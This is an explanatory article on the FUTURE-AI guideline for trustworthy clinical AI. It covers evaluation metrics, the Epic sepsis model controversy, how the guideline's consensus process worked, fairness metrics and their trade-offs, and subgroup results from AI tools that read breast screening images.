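# The FUTURE-AI guideline for trustworthy clinical AI: its six principles, their use in practice, and the case for grounding them in measurement

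## Clinical AI and the doubts about it before 2021

FUTURE-AI is a guideline for artificial intelligence in healthcare. An international consortium began work on it in 2021 and published it in the medical journal *BMJ* in February 2025. It contains 30 recommendations for the people who build, test, deploy and monitor clinical AI tools. Most of the recommendations fall under six principles whose initials spell FUTURE: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. The rest fall under a general category.

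A clinical AI tool is software that uses a trained model to inform diagnosis, prognosis, treatment or the running of care. A program trains the model by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit the known answers in a large set of past cases, so nobody writes the model's rules by hand. By September 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration had approved 343 such medical devices, most of them for radiology (Badal, Lee and Esserman, 2023, *Guiding principles for the responsible development of artificial intelligence tools for healthcare*).

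One example of clinical AI is a breast cancer screening tool that takes a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, and outputs the probability that the woman has cancer as a number between 0 and 1. A radiologist sees that number alongside the image and decides whether to call her back for more tests.

### How developers test such a tool

The training data for this tool might be 50,000 old mammograms, each paired with a record of whether the woman turned out to have cancer. Developers hold back other cases as test data and use them only at the end, to measure performance. The two sets must be separate because a model can fit the quirks of its training images and score well on them but be useless on new ones.

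External validation is a harder test because it uses data from sites or periods not used in training, such as mammograms from a hospital in another country with a different make of scanner. Badal and colleagues point out that developers often take their external data from similar, well-resourced places such as academic hospitals, so a good result mainly shows that the tool works in more places of that kind.

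The tool gives a probability, so someone has to choose a threshold above which it flags a case for a second examination. Suppose that 1,000 women attend screening, that 10 of them have cancer, and that the hospital sets the threshold at 5%. The tool flags 9 of the 10 women with cancer, so its sensitivity, the share of true cases that it flags, is 90%. It also flags 99 of the 990 women without cancer. Its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag, is therefore 891 out of 990, which is also 90%.

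Only 9 of the 108 women the tool flagged, about 8%, have cancer, even though its sensitivity and specificity both sound good. That 8% is the positive predictive value, the chance that a flagged person has the disease. It depends heavily on how common the disease is. In a clinic where 100 in every 1,000 women have cancer, a tool with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag 90 women with cancer and 90 without, so the predictive value would be 50%.

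Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed cancers, so where to set it depends on what the tool is for. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (Starke, Gille and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray tool that writes automatic reports for scans it classes as normal and passes the rest to a radiologist. In a test on about 10,000 Finnish X-rays, its sensitivity was 99.8% and its specificity 36.4%. To miss so few abnormal scans, it had to send nearly two thirds of the normal ones to a radiologist.

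Since every threshold gives a different pair of figures, researchers also report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which does not depend on the threshold chosen. It equals the probability that the model ranks a case with the disease above a case without it, as Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. A perfect model scores 1 and a coin flip scores 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the cases. Probability calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match the actual frequency of disease: of the women to whom the tool assigns a 10% chance of cancer, about 10 in every 100 should have it.

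All of these figures depend on knowing the right answer for each case, which is not straightforward for breast cancer. Ductal carcinoma in situ is a very early tumour that only sometimes progresses to invasive cancer. Badal and colleagues note that some AI tools for predicting breast cancer risk do not distinguish it from invasive cancer. Such a tool could score well on its test data and still maintain, or even increase, the number of women treated unnecessarily.

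### The sepsis model

Another widely reported failure also centred on a disagreement about the right answer. Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the organs, and it is hard to recognise while it is developing. In 2018 Epic Systems, the largest American vendor of electronic health records, released a model to predict it. Epic had built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model used a weighted sum of measurements and events in a patient's record to produce a risk score between 0 and 100. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it.

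In June 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the Epic sepsis model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, a retrospective cohort study using existing records. According to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021), the study covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The team defined sepsis by clinical criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and gave the model no credit for alerts that came after a clinician had intervened.

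Epic's own documents put the AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. The Michigan team measured 0.63. When they set the alert at a score of 6 or more, sensitivity was 33% and specificity 83%, and only 12% of the alerts were for patients who had sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. These rates translate into roughly the following numbers of hospital stays:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
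| Alert | 840 | 6,100 | 6,940 |
| No alert | 1,710 | 29,800 | 31,510 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed two thirds of sepsis cases but still raised an alert in nearly one in five hospital stays. Even if clinicians responded only to each patient's first alert, they would have to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis, as Singh explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

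Singh gave two reasons for the large gap, both concerning the data used to train the model. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which different hospitals and departments use differently. Wong said in MedCity News (2021) that the model was in essence "trained to identify which patients will be billed for sepsis". Epic had also dated the start of sepsis to the moment when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. A model trained on that definition can do well by picking up signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis, but those are the patients for whom an alert is least needed. The two sides had measured different things, and Singh did not accuse Epic of a mistake in its analysis.

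A tool for allocating extra care had failed because of a similar substitution. In 2019 a study in *Science* examined software from the health services company Optum, which hospitals across the United States used to pick out patients with the greatest future needs. The developers had used healthcare costs as a stand-in for need. According to Starke and colleagues, Black patients received lower risk scores than equally sick White patients, although the model had no information about race. Costs, like billing codes, are easy to extract from a database, and both models predicted an administrative record instead of the patient's condition.

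Epic disputed the Michigan findings. A spokesperson told TechTarget that the researchers had picked a threshold that flags many patients, that they had skipped the fine-tuning a hospital needs to do before using the model, and that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

The complaint about the threshold is a partial answer to the 12% predictive value, since a higher threshold would have reduced the number of false alarms. But it would also have missed more than two thirds of the cases, and the AUROC is the same whatever threshold a hospital chooses. The researchers themselves reported the 183 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time, 7% of all the sepsis cases. Finding these patients might well have saved lives, but it would have taken nearly 7,000 alerts, or about 38 for each of them,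 and clinicians who receive that many false alarms tend to stop responding to them.

Later studies supported the Michigan result. Patel and colleagues pooled three external validations with more than 900,000 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65, with figures for single hospitals between 0.54 and 0.72. Later evidence also supported the suspicion that the model was following the doctors. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024), the model was no more accurate than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients had received tests or treatment.

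Epic's point about fine-tuning has held up better. In 2022 the company released a second version, which uses a different type of model that each hospital can tune to its own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it first. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version outperformed the old one at every site. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from local tuning, because Epic had also changed the type of model and the study did not test the new version untuned.

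Even this better model needed very different thresholds at different sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system would have had to set the threshold at 14 and another at 37. A hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could miss many more cases than it expected, or overwhelm its nurses with alerts. The positive predictive value was still only 13% to 26%. Wong and colleagues conclude that every hospital should validate the model on its own patients before relying on it. Evidence that a tool works at the site where people will use it is called local validity, and an average over many hospitals cannot provide it.

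### The guidance that existed

Developers and hospitals had some advice in these years. Researchers had begun to write reporting checklists, which set out the details a study must include. CONSORT-AI (2020) covers clinical trials of AI tools, and CLAIM (2020) covers studies of AI in medical imaging. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI in 2019. In 2020 it added ALTAI, a list of questions that developers in any industry can use to assess their own systems. In 2021 the World Health Organization issued a report on the ethics and governance of AI for health. Its six principles range from protecting human autonomy to making AI "responsive and sustainable".

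The FUTURE-AI consortium thought each of these left something out. In *FUTURE-AI*, Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues (2025) object that reporting checklists promote complete descriptions of how a tool was developed and evaluated but do not set out good practice for developing or deploying it. The WHO wrote for health ministries and government agencies, so its guidance did not go into technical and clinical questions. ALTAI dealt with AI in general and did not address the particular risks of medicine. Other researchers had proposed good practices for healthcare AI, but these lacked wide international agreement and did not cover a tool's whole life from design to monitoring.

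These complaints are more about scope than quality, and they come from authors introducing their own guideline, but the one about the European documents has independent support. In *How to achieve trustworthy artificial intelligence for health*, Bærøe, Miyata-Sturm and Henden (2020) used global health as a test case and argued that the 2019 guidelines left too much to local discretion to foster trustworthy AI worldwide.

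The sepsis model illustrates the complaint about checklists. Researchers use a checklist when they write up a study for a journal, but a hospital can start using a vendor's model without any such study. Vendors also may not follow reporting guidelines where they exist. Researchers at Stanford compared the documentation of widely used clinical models with published guidelines and found, according to Stanford HAI, that most of it revealed little about whether anyone had tested the models for fairness, long-term reliability or usefulness. Full documentation would have helped the hospitals that bought the sepsis model by showing them the billing codes, but they would still have had to work out how to test the model on their own patients and when to turn it off.

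Lekadir and colleagues also write that AI lacks universally accepted measures for quality assurance, unlike medical equipment.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Much of this guidance has the word "trustworthy" in its title, which is easy to confuse with "trusted". Trustworthiness is the property of a system that would justify trust, which is an attitude of its users. The experts whom Starke and colleagues brought together settled on a minimal definition of trusting an AI system, which is giving it discretionary power over a specific healthcare task while expecting a benefit and risking being let down.

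Clinicians can trust a tool too much or too little. Hospitals that acted on the first sepsis model's alerts trusted an untrustworthy tool, and a campaign to raise clinicians' confidence would have made that problem worse. The opposite error, which Starke and colleagues call "unwarranted distrust", occurs when a radiologist ignores a mammogram tool that works well on her patients. Their panel agreed that the aim should be warranted trust, meaning trust that rests on good grounds.

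Philosophers disagree about what trustworthiness is. On one account it is simply reliability, so tests like the Michigan study could largely settle whether a tool is trustworthy. On an older account a trustworthy party must also have a suitable motive, such as goodwill, and software has none. Starke and colleagues suggest that for tools like Optum's it is better to ask whether the institutions behind the software are competent and open, and whether they introduced it to improve patients' health or to cut costs. An AUROC does not measure an institution's competence, openness or motives.

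The FUTURE-AI guideline defines a trustworthy tool as one that is technically robust, clinically safe, ethically sound and legally compliant. It also aims for patients, clinicians and authorities to trust and accept such tools, so that hospitals will adopt them. But people will not necessarily trust a tool that meets the definition. *Advocating for trust in and trustworthy AI to transform evidence synthesis* (Fletcher, 2025) warns that users' trust depends heavily on their own beliefs and experience, and that developers should not assume people will trust a system because it is open and transparent. The paper is about software for reviewing research literature, but its warning applies to clinical AI too.

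## 2021 to 2025: how the guideline was written and agreed

FUTURE-AI began as guidance for medical imaging alone. Five EU-funded research projects (EuCanImage, PRIMAGE, CHAIMELEON, INCISIVE and ProCAncer-I) had formed a network called AI for Health Imaging (AI4HI). In 2021, sixteen researchers led by Karim Lekadir of the University of Barcelona published a first version based on the network's experience. All sixteen worked in Spain, Greece, Italy, Portugal or the Netherlands.

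The six principles were already in place, and Lekadir and colleagues listed 55 points under them for developers to check, including ten on fairness and seven on universality. Many were quite specific. Developers could look for bias with AI Fairness 360, a software toolkit from IBM. Different programs can calculate different values for the same numerical feature of a scan, so developers who built models on such features were to use software that followed the conventions of the Imaging Biomarker Standardisation Initiative, or a statistical correction called ComBat. None of these three names appears in the 30 recommendations of 2025.

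Lekadir and colleagues drew the six principles from a literature review. They collected the requirements that other writers and public bodies most often set for trustworthy AI and sorted them into six groups. For example, they put monitoring, auditing and accountability under traceability. They then ordered the groups so that their initials spelled a memorable word, FUTURE.

FUTURE-AI was modelled on FAIR, a 2016 guideline for making research data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Researchers and public authorities have adopted FAIR widely, although Lekadir and colleagues acknowledge that it has little on privacy and security. FUTURE-AI's six headings also had no obvious place for privacy at first, and the experts who reviewed them asked for a seventh, general category to cover privacy, regulation and effects on society. The headings are also a loose guide to the recommendations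 under them. The authors grouped safety and security with robustness, but put safety in a Usability recommendation and security in a general one.

### From 55 recommendations to 30

The consortium used a modified Delphi process, in which experts rate a list of proposals, the organisers revise it in light of the ratings and comments, and the experts rate it again until they largely agree. Six working groups of three people, all from the five projects, wrote the first list. They then removed overlaps, such as a duty to report bias that two groups had proposed, which left 55 recommendations.

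The consortium then grew to 72 members, including ethicists, lawyers, social scientists and people from industry. The organisers found new members through the literature, their own networks and online searches, looking especially for people from missing disciplines and regions. In an online survey, the members rated each recommendation on a five-point scale from "absolutely essential" to "not important at all". They could also propose new wording, mergers and additions.

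The organisers took forward the recommendations that had more than 90% agreement. They discarded those that drew a lot of negative feedback, which Lekadir and colleagues report were mainly ones that named specific methods. They merged others to keep the guideline short. That left 22 recommendations and a list of 16 points on which the members disagreed.

In the third round the consortium widened the scope from imaging to all of healthcare, because most of the recommendations seemed to apply generally. It also added recommendations in the new general category, bringing the total to 30, according to the *BMJ* account. The members then commented in writing on how clear, feasible and relevant each recommendation was. Lekadir and Martijn Starmans of Erasmus MC in Rotterdam drafted the paper, and the members suggested examples of methods to go with the recommendations.

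The organisers then brought in 44 people who had not yet taken part, chosen to add patient advocates, regulatory experts and more members from Africa, Latin America and Asia. The newcomers voted on each recommendation and could answer that they had not understood it. When they reached no clear agreement, the cause was usually unclear wording. The guideline's structure was already settled, so they influenced its phrasing more than what it covered.

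The consortium dealt with the remaining disputes in four online meetings in June 2023, then held a final online vote. By then it had 117 members from 50 countries, made up of the original 72, some of the 44 and several others. Every recommendation passed with less than 5% disagreement, which means that at most five people opposed any one of them if all 117 voted.

### What the experts disagreed about

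One dispute was over adversarial attacks, in which someone deliberately alters the input to make a model fail, for instance by changing the pixels of a mammogram too slightly for a radiologist to notice. An early draft recommended that developers systematically test every tool against these attacks. Many experts thought this was a cybersecurity matter, so the consortium moved it into the general recommendation on privacy and security. Developers should still protect their tools and check regularly that the protection works, but there is no longer a separate recommendation to test the model by attacking it.

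Another draft recommendation was that third parties should carry out clinical evaluations. The consortium dropped it at the June meetings as impractical on a large scale, especially where resources are limited. The Michigan study of the first sepsis model shows how valuable an outside evaluation can be. The objection is still serious, since a small hospital may have no outside evaluator to call on, and a rule it cannot follow could keep a useful tool from its patients. But the consortium could instead have kept the recommendation at the lower of its two ratings, as it did with four others. The published guideline mentions an outside company only as an example of who might audit a tool after deployment.

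The members also disagreed about whether clinical evaluation should take place at many centres or at the hospital that will use the tool. The final list includes both, as Universality 3 and Universality 4. This is sensible because evaluation at many centres helps a vendor decide where to offer its tool, while local evaluation helps a hospital decide whether to use it.

The fourth dispute was over the word "heterogeneous" in the draft's recommendation to train models on "diverse, heterogeneous data". Many experts found it ambiguous and preferred "representative". The change also affects which data meet the recommendation. Lekadir and colleagues had described a study of software that outlines the heart on scans. Its training data were 80% White and 20% from other ethnic groups, and its accuracy was 93% for White patients and 83% for Chinese patients. In a country where four people in five are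 White, those training data would be representative in this respect, but the model would still work less well for the minority. The 2021 paper had called for data balanced "as much as possible" across ethnic groups, which in such a country would mean collecting extra scans from the smaller groups. The 2025 text partly makes up for the change by recommending that developers enrich their training data to cover the variations they have identified.

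### The agreed list

The consortium rated each recommendation twice, once for proof-of-concept tools, which are still experimental, and once for deployable tools, which will affect the care of patients. The only ratings available were "recommended" and "highly recommended". Sorted by rating, the list looks like this, with each recommendation's number in front of it:

| | Highly recommended at both stages | Highly recommended only for deployable tools | Recommended at both stages |
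|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 1 Define sources of bias | 3 Evaluate bias and corrections for it | 2 Collect data on patients' attributes and on the data's origin |
| Universality | 1 Define clinical settings; 3 Evaluate on external data or at several sites | 4 Show local clinical validity | 2 Use community standards |
| Traceability | 2 Provide documentation | 1 Manage risks; 3 Control quality of inputs and outputs; 4 Audit and update; 5 Log usage; 6 Set up governance | |
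| Usability | 1 Define intended use and user requirements | 2 Provide for human oversight; 3 Train users; 4 Evaluate user experience; 5 Evaluate clinical utility and safety | |
| Robustness | 1 Define sources of data variation; 2 Train on representative data; 3 Evaluate robustness | | |
| Explainability | 1 Define the need for explanations | | 2 Evaluate explanations with users |
| General | 1 Engage stakeholders; 2 Protect privacy and security; 3 Act on identified risks; 4 Plan the evaluation | 5 Comply with regulations; 6 Investigate ethical issues | 7 Investigate social and environmental issues |

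In total, 13 items are highly recommended for proof-of-concept tools and 26 for deployable ones. A research team can do most of the 13 at its desk or with data it can obtain, while most of the items added for deployable tools need a working hospital. Bias testing is an exception. A team with the right data can do it at any time, but it is highly recommended only for deployable tools, whereas robustness tests and tests on external data are highly recommended from the start.

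The low rating of Universality 2 reflects a large change since 2021, when the whole principle of universality was about standards. Lekadir and colleagues illustrated the need for standards with COVID-19. Some groups sorted chest scans into two categories, others into four or six, and others scored the severity of damage on scales up to 24 or 35, which made results hard to compare. The seven checklist points of 2021 called for shared clinical definitions, annotation formats, metrics and reference datasets. By 2025 the principle was mainly about whether a tool works in new places, and most of the material on standards had shrunk to one recommendation with the lower rating at both stages.

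The list of recommendations also changed between the first preprint, which the consortium posted in September 2023, and the version later published in the *BMJ*. The preprint credited 118 experts from 51 countries and had only 28 recommendations. The two added later were General 3, on acting on identified risks, and Usability 2, which took over human oversight from Traceability 6. Lekadir and colleagues reported less than 5% disagreement for both lists. According to the *BMJ* paper, the list reached 30 in the third round, before the meetings of June 2023, which does not quite fit with a September preprint that had 28. The two accounts also differ on the first survey, which went to more than 100 experts in the preprint's account and 72 in the *BMJ*'s.

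In a revised preprint with all 30 recommendations, the number highly recommended for proof-of-concept tools is 12 in the text but 13 in the table. Twelve was correct for the earlier list of 28. Adding General 3 raised the number to 13, and the authors probably forgot to update the text. The *BMJ* version omits the count from its text, and its table has 13.

### How much the vote can prove

Agreement among 117 people from so many countries and professions is good evidence that the recommendations are understandable and that few specialists find them unreasonable. It is weaker evidence that following them makes a tool safer, because the consortium collected opinions and did not compare tools built with and without the guideline.

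The 5% figure also comes from a final vote held after the organisers had removed disagreement by discarding unpopular proposals and rewording disputed ones. The voters were consortium members, and the paper they were approving would list them as authors. Some of the 44 later recruits had not joined, and if those were the less convinced ones, the vote overstates support. Lekadir and colleagues conceded in the first preprint that some AI experts might disagree with particular recommendations or find others missing. The *BMJ* version does not repeat this.

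Patients had little part in the process. The consortium looked for patient advocates in the sixth round, but Lekadir and colleagues say that direct involvement of patients and the public "was not feasible" because the project had no dedicated funding. Their first general recommendation is that developers continuously engage with patient representatives, among others, though developers with small budgets could also cite a lack of funding.

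Eleven members declared commercial interests, such as shares in AI companies, consultancies, patents or research money from manufacturers. One worked for two companies, Kheiron Medical Technologies and HeartFlow. Another member, who declared no such ties, was a statistics editor at the *BMJ*. A panel on clinical AI needs people who have built it, and many of them will have commercial ties. Some outcomes suit developers, including the decision to drop third-party evaluation. But the published reasons for that decision are plausible, and there is no sign in the record that commercial interests swayed a vote.

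### Why the wording is general

The voting rules put specific proposals at a disadvantage. Suppose all 72 members had wanted a minimum sensitivity for cancer screening tools, but 40 favoured 90% and 32 favoured 95%. Neither figure would have reached 90% agreement, so both would have failed, while a recommendation to "evaluate sensitivity" would have passed unanimously. The same thing happens with methods, because experts who all want developers to test for bias may each prefer a different test.

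The wider scope also pushed the guideline towards more general advice. Correcting for differences between scanners doesn't help a tool that reads written notes, so advice like the 2021 point about ComBat would have had to be dropped even if every radiologist on the panel had supported it. Together, the two pressures help explain why the guideline sets so few thresholds.

Some of the detail returned in the *BMJ* paper as examples in its long tables of practical steps. One example is a fairness criterion that the rates at which a tool gives a positive result in two groups should differ by no more than 0.1, or ten percentage points. The figure comes from the paper on AI Fairness 360, the toolkit that the 2021 authors had recommended by name. In the 2025 guideline, the criterion is one option, which developers may ignore.

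Lekadir and colleagues say they kept the wording general deliberately. They argue that no single approach could suit radiology, genomics, mobile health and electronic records, that some recommendations have no standard yet, and that existing standards may change. They give the example of privacy, which a developer can protect by removing identifying details from patients' data, encrypting it, or using federated learning, in which each hospital trains the model on its own records and shares only the resulting changes to the model. The best choice depends on the project. For the same reason, the developer's first task under most of the principles is to work out what matters for the particular tool, such as which biases are likely or where people will use it.

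This is a good argument against prescribing techniques. It is a weaker argument against setting performance targets, because a guideline can state how well a tool must perform and leave the technique open. A single target would often be wrong, though, just as no single alert threshold suited every hospital that used the second sepsis model. Specialists in each use would have to set the targets. A panel of only breast radiologists, for example, might well agree on a minimum sensitivity for a mammogram tool. Lekadir and colleagues list developing methods for particular medical fields as future work.

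## Fairness and universality in the 2025 guideline

A clinical AI tool can work well on average but poorly for a particular group of patients or at a particular hospital. The Fairness and Universality principles address these problems. Under Fairness, a tool should perform equally well for everyone, although Lekadir and colleagues accept that perfect equality may be impossible, in which case performance should be "at least highly similar" across subgroups. Under Universality, a tool should work for new patients and clinicians, and at new sites where relevant.

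Lekadir and colleagues assign most of the work to the development team and let each project decide how to divide it. They list practical steps for each recommendation but do not define what would prove that the steps were taken, so the last column of this table is an inference from those steps.

| | When | Who | What an outsider could ask to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness 1: define sources of bias | Design | Developers with clinicians, patients and ethicists | A list of likely biases, with reasons |
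| Fairness 2: collect attributes | Development | Developers, with ethics approval | Number of patients in each subgroup, and of missing entries |
| Fairness 3: evaluate bias | Evaluation | Developers | Results by subgroup, corrections tried, bias that remains |
| Universality 1: define settings | Design | Developers with clinicians | A list of intended settings and how they differ |
| Universality 2: use standards | Design | Developers | Names and versions of the standards |
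| Universality 3: external evaluation | Evaluation | Developers and test sites | Results on data from outside the training set |
| Universality 4: local validity | Deployment | Vendor or hospital, by agreement | Results on the site's own recent patients |

### Bias and the data needed to find it

For Fairness 1, the team behind a mammogram tool would ask which women it might serve badly. Standard factors to consider are age, ethnicity and income. Others depend on the task, such as Lekadir and colleagues' examples of skin colour for skin cancer tools and breast density for breast cancer tools. Dense breast tissue can hide a tumour on an X-ray. The team should also consider who labelled the images, since the model will learn their habits too.

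For Fairness 2, developers collect these attributes, along with where each scan came from and which machine took it. Without this information, nobody can check for bias later. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (Kundu, Doo et al., 2025) uses two large collections of mammograms. The collection from Emory University includes the patients' race, but the 54,706 mammograms that the Radiological Society of North America released for a competition in 2022 do not, so researchers cannot use them to check whether a model works equally well for Black and White women.

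Collecting patients' attributes puts their privacy at risk. A record with a woman's age, ethnicity, home district and a rare second illness may fit only one person, even after the hospital has removed her name. Lekadir and colleagues want patients to consent and an ethics committee to approve the collection, weighing the benefit of detecting discrimination against the risk that someone will re-identify the patients.

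Fairness 2 has only the lower of the two ratings, even for deployable tools, and Fairness 3 applies only "when possible", meaning when the attributes are available. A developer can therefore avoid reporting ethnic bias by not collecting data on ethnicity.

When some patients' attributes are missing, developers can estimate them or leave those patients out. Errors in the estimates blur real differences between groups, and the patients left out may be the ones the health service already serves worst.

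### Three ways to measure a difference

For Fairness 3, developers compare the groups using a fairness metric, try to correct any bias they find, and report what remains. The suggested metrics include statistical parity, true positive rates and equalised odds. For two groups A and B, with the vertical bar meaning "given", they are:

- Statistical parity difference = P(flagged | B) − P(flagged | A)
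- True positive rate gap = P(flagged | ill, B) − P(flagged | ill, A)
- Equalised odds: the true positive rate gap is zero, and so is the false positive rate gap, P(flagged | healthy, B) − P(flagged | healthy, A)

The true positive rate is the sensitivity, and the false positive rate is 1 minus the specificity. Calculating the statistical parity difference does not require knowing who is ill, but calculating the other two metrics does.

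A classifier can fail one fairness metric and fully satisfy another. Suppose that 20% of group A and 5% of group B have a disease, and that a perfect classifier flags every ill person and nobody else. Its statistical parity difference is 0.05 − 0.20 = −0.15, which is outside the guideline's example range of −0.1 to 0.1. Yet its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is 0% in both groups, so it satisfies equalised odds exactly.

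Enforcing parity here would harm patients. If the tool had to flag 12% of each group, it would flag 120 of every 1,000 people in group A, where 200 are ill, and miss at least 80 of them, or 40%. In group B, it would flag 120 of every 1,000 people, where only 50 are ill, so at least 70 healthy people would have unnecessary tests. Developers could also meet the criterion by flagging 200 people in A and 100 in B, a difference of exactly −0.1. The tool could then still catch everyone who is ill, but 50 healthy people in B would have tests only so that the tool met the criterion. *The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) makes the same objection to equal flag rates when a condition really is more common in one group than another.

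The criterion is too lenient for a rare disease. Typically, fewer than 1% of women at a breast screening visit have a cancer that screening will find. A tool that flagged 7% of White women and no Black women would have a parity difference of 0.07 and would meet the criterion, even though it missed every cancer in Black women.

Statistical parity is still useful when the record of who is ill is unreliable. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) points out that a model can satisfy equalised odds and still preserve a bias in the recorded outcomes. Optum's software, which predicted healthcare costs, could have satisfied equalised odds with respect to costs and still have underestimated how ill Black patients were. A gap in flag rates is a reason to check the labels, though it doesn't prove bias.

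Mammogram labels can have a similar weakness. Kundu and colleagues counted an Emory mammogram as positive if a radiologist had rated it suspicious or worse, whether or not a biopsy later found cancer. A model trained on those labels partly learns what radiologists find suspicious.

### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

The meaning of a tool's output can also differ between groups. If a score of 10% meant a 10% chance of cancer for White women but a 5% chance for Black women, doctors who relied on it would overestimate the risk for Black women. Probability calibration within each group prevents this. But when prevalence differs between groups, no imperfect tool can have both this calibration and equal error rates across groups.

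This conflict became widely known through COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica showed that COMPAS violated equalised odds and accused its maker, Northpointe, of racial discrimination. Northpointe replied that the score was calibrated. Both statistical claims were correct. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) credits the theorem that explains this to two 2017 papers, one by Kleinberg and colleagues and one by Chouldechova.

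The proof for risk scores is short. If a tool is calibrated in a group, its average score there equals the group's prevalence, p. Now suppose that the errors are also equal, in the sense that ill people have the same average score, s₁, in both groups and healthy people have the same average score, s₀, in both. Each group's average is a mix of the two:

p = p·s₁ + (1 − p)·s₀

This rearranges to p(1 − s₁ + s₀) = s₀. The equation must hold for both p = 0.20 and p = 0.05 with the same s₁ and s₀, which is possible only if the bracket is zero. Then s₀ = 0 and s₁ = 1, so the tool gives every ill person a score of 100% and every healthy person a score of 0%. The only exceptions to the theorem are therefore perfect prediction and equal prevalence.

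Yes-or-no flags have the same problem. The positive predictive value depends on prevalence as follows:

PPV = sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

With a sensitivity and specificity of 90% in both groups, equalised odds holds, but a flagged person has a 69% chance of being ill in group A and a 32% chance in group B.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) finds that calibration is hard to reconcile with even a much weaker condition, that a weighted sum of the two error rates be equal across groups. By contrast, *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) finds that if differences of up to five percentage points count as equal, many combinations of error rates satisfy several metrics at once, even when prevalence differs by 20 points.

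In the example, a tool could have a sensitivity of 90% in both groups, a specificity of 97.5% in A and 99.3% in B, and predictive values of 90% in A and 87% in B, so all the gaps would be below five points. But this only shows that such a tool is mathematically possible. A developer whose tool has a specificity of 90% would need to eliminate at least three quarters of its false alarms to reach these specificities.

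*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) proposes another way around the theorem, which is to require calibration only from the scores and equal error rates only from the yes-or-no decisions. A flag would still mean different things in the two groups, but a doctor who also saw the score could take that into account.

The metric should depend on what people will do with the output. If a screening tool decides whose mammogram gets a second look, the worst error is a missed cancer, so the true positive rate gap is the natural metric. If a doctor and patient will use a risk score to decide on surgery, calibration matters more because they will weigh the number itself.

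Both fit the Fairness principle better than statistical parity does, because the principle is about equal performance. But Lekadir and colleagues do not rank the metrics, and their examples for Fairness 3 do not include calibration. A developer could test several metrics and report the one that the tool passes. Choosing the metric and the largest acceptable gap at the design stage would prevent this. *A Review of Methods for Trustworthy AI in Medical Imaging* (2026) suggests concrete metrics for meeting the recommendations in that field.

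### Subgroup results from breast screening

*Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model* (Brown-Mulry, Isaac and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool that reads three-dimensional mammograms on 163,449 past screening examinations of 59,358 women at four Emory hospitals. Lunit, the South Korean company that makes the tool, partly funded the study and employs three of its authors. The test of fairness was demanding because Black women made up only 4% of the patients in the tool's training data but had 46% of the examinations at Emory.

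| Subgroup | Cancers | Sensitivity | False positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 619 | 77% | 7% | 0.92 |
| Black women | 653 | 71% | 7% | 0.91 |
| Asian women | 61 | 69% | 8% | 0.88 |
| Extremely dense breasts | 51 | 62% | 7% | 0.87 |
| Invasive cancers | 914 | 83% | 7% | 0.94 |
| Non-invasive cancers | 454 | 55% | 7% | 0.85 |

Brown-Mulry and colleagues conclude that performance did not differ significantly by race. The AUROC figures support this, but at the tool's commercial threshold, sensitivity differs by six percentage points between White and Black women. A simple comparison of the two proportions gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 11 points, which excludes zero. With so many subgroups, one such gap could easily be due to chance, but someone who looked only at the AUROC would not have noticed it.

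The largest gap is between types of cancer. The tool missed nearly half of the non-invasive cancers, most of which were ductal carcinoma in situ. Missing one of these generally does less harm than missing an invasive cancer. The result shows why Fairness 1 includes medical as well as demographic attributes, because a team that checked only race and age would have overlooked the tool's main weakness.

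In a larger British study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) compared Google's mammogram tool with human readers, using the records of 115,973 women from five National Health Service (NHS) screening services. They checked whether the tool's sensitivity in each subgroup was at most five percentage points below that of the first radiologist or radiographer to read the images. They found no systematic disparities by age, ethnicity, deprivation or breast density. The result was inconclusive for women of mixed ethnicity, because that group had only 21 cancers.

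Having too few cases in a subgroup is a general obstacle to Fairness 3. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a subgroup needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers for a margin of error of five percentage points. They equate this with 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, but the five services detected about 8 cancers per 1,000 women, and at that rate it would take 19,000 to 25,000. The Emory study had enough cancers in Black and White women but far too few in Asian women.

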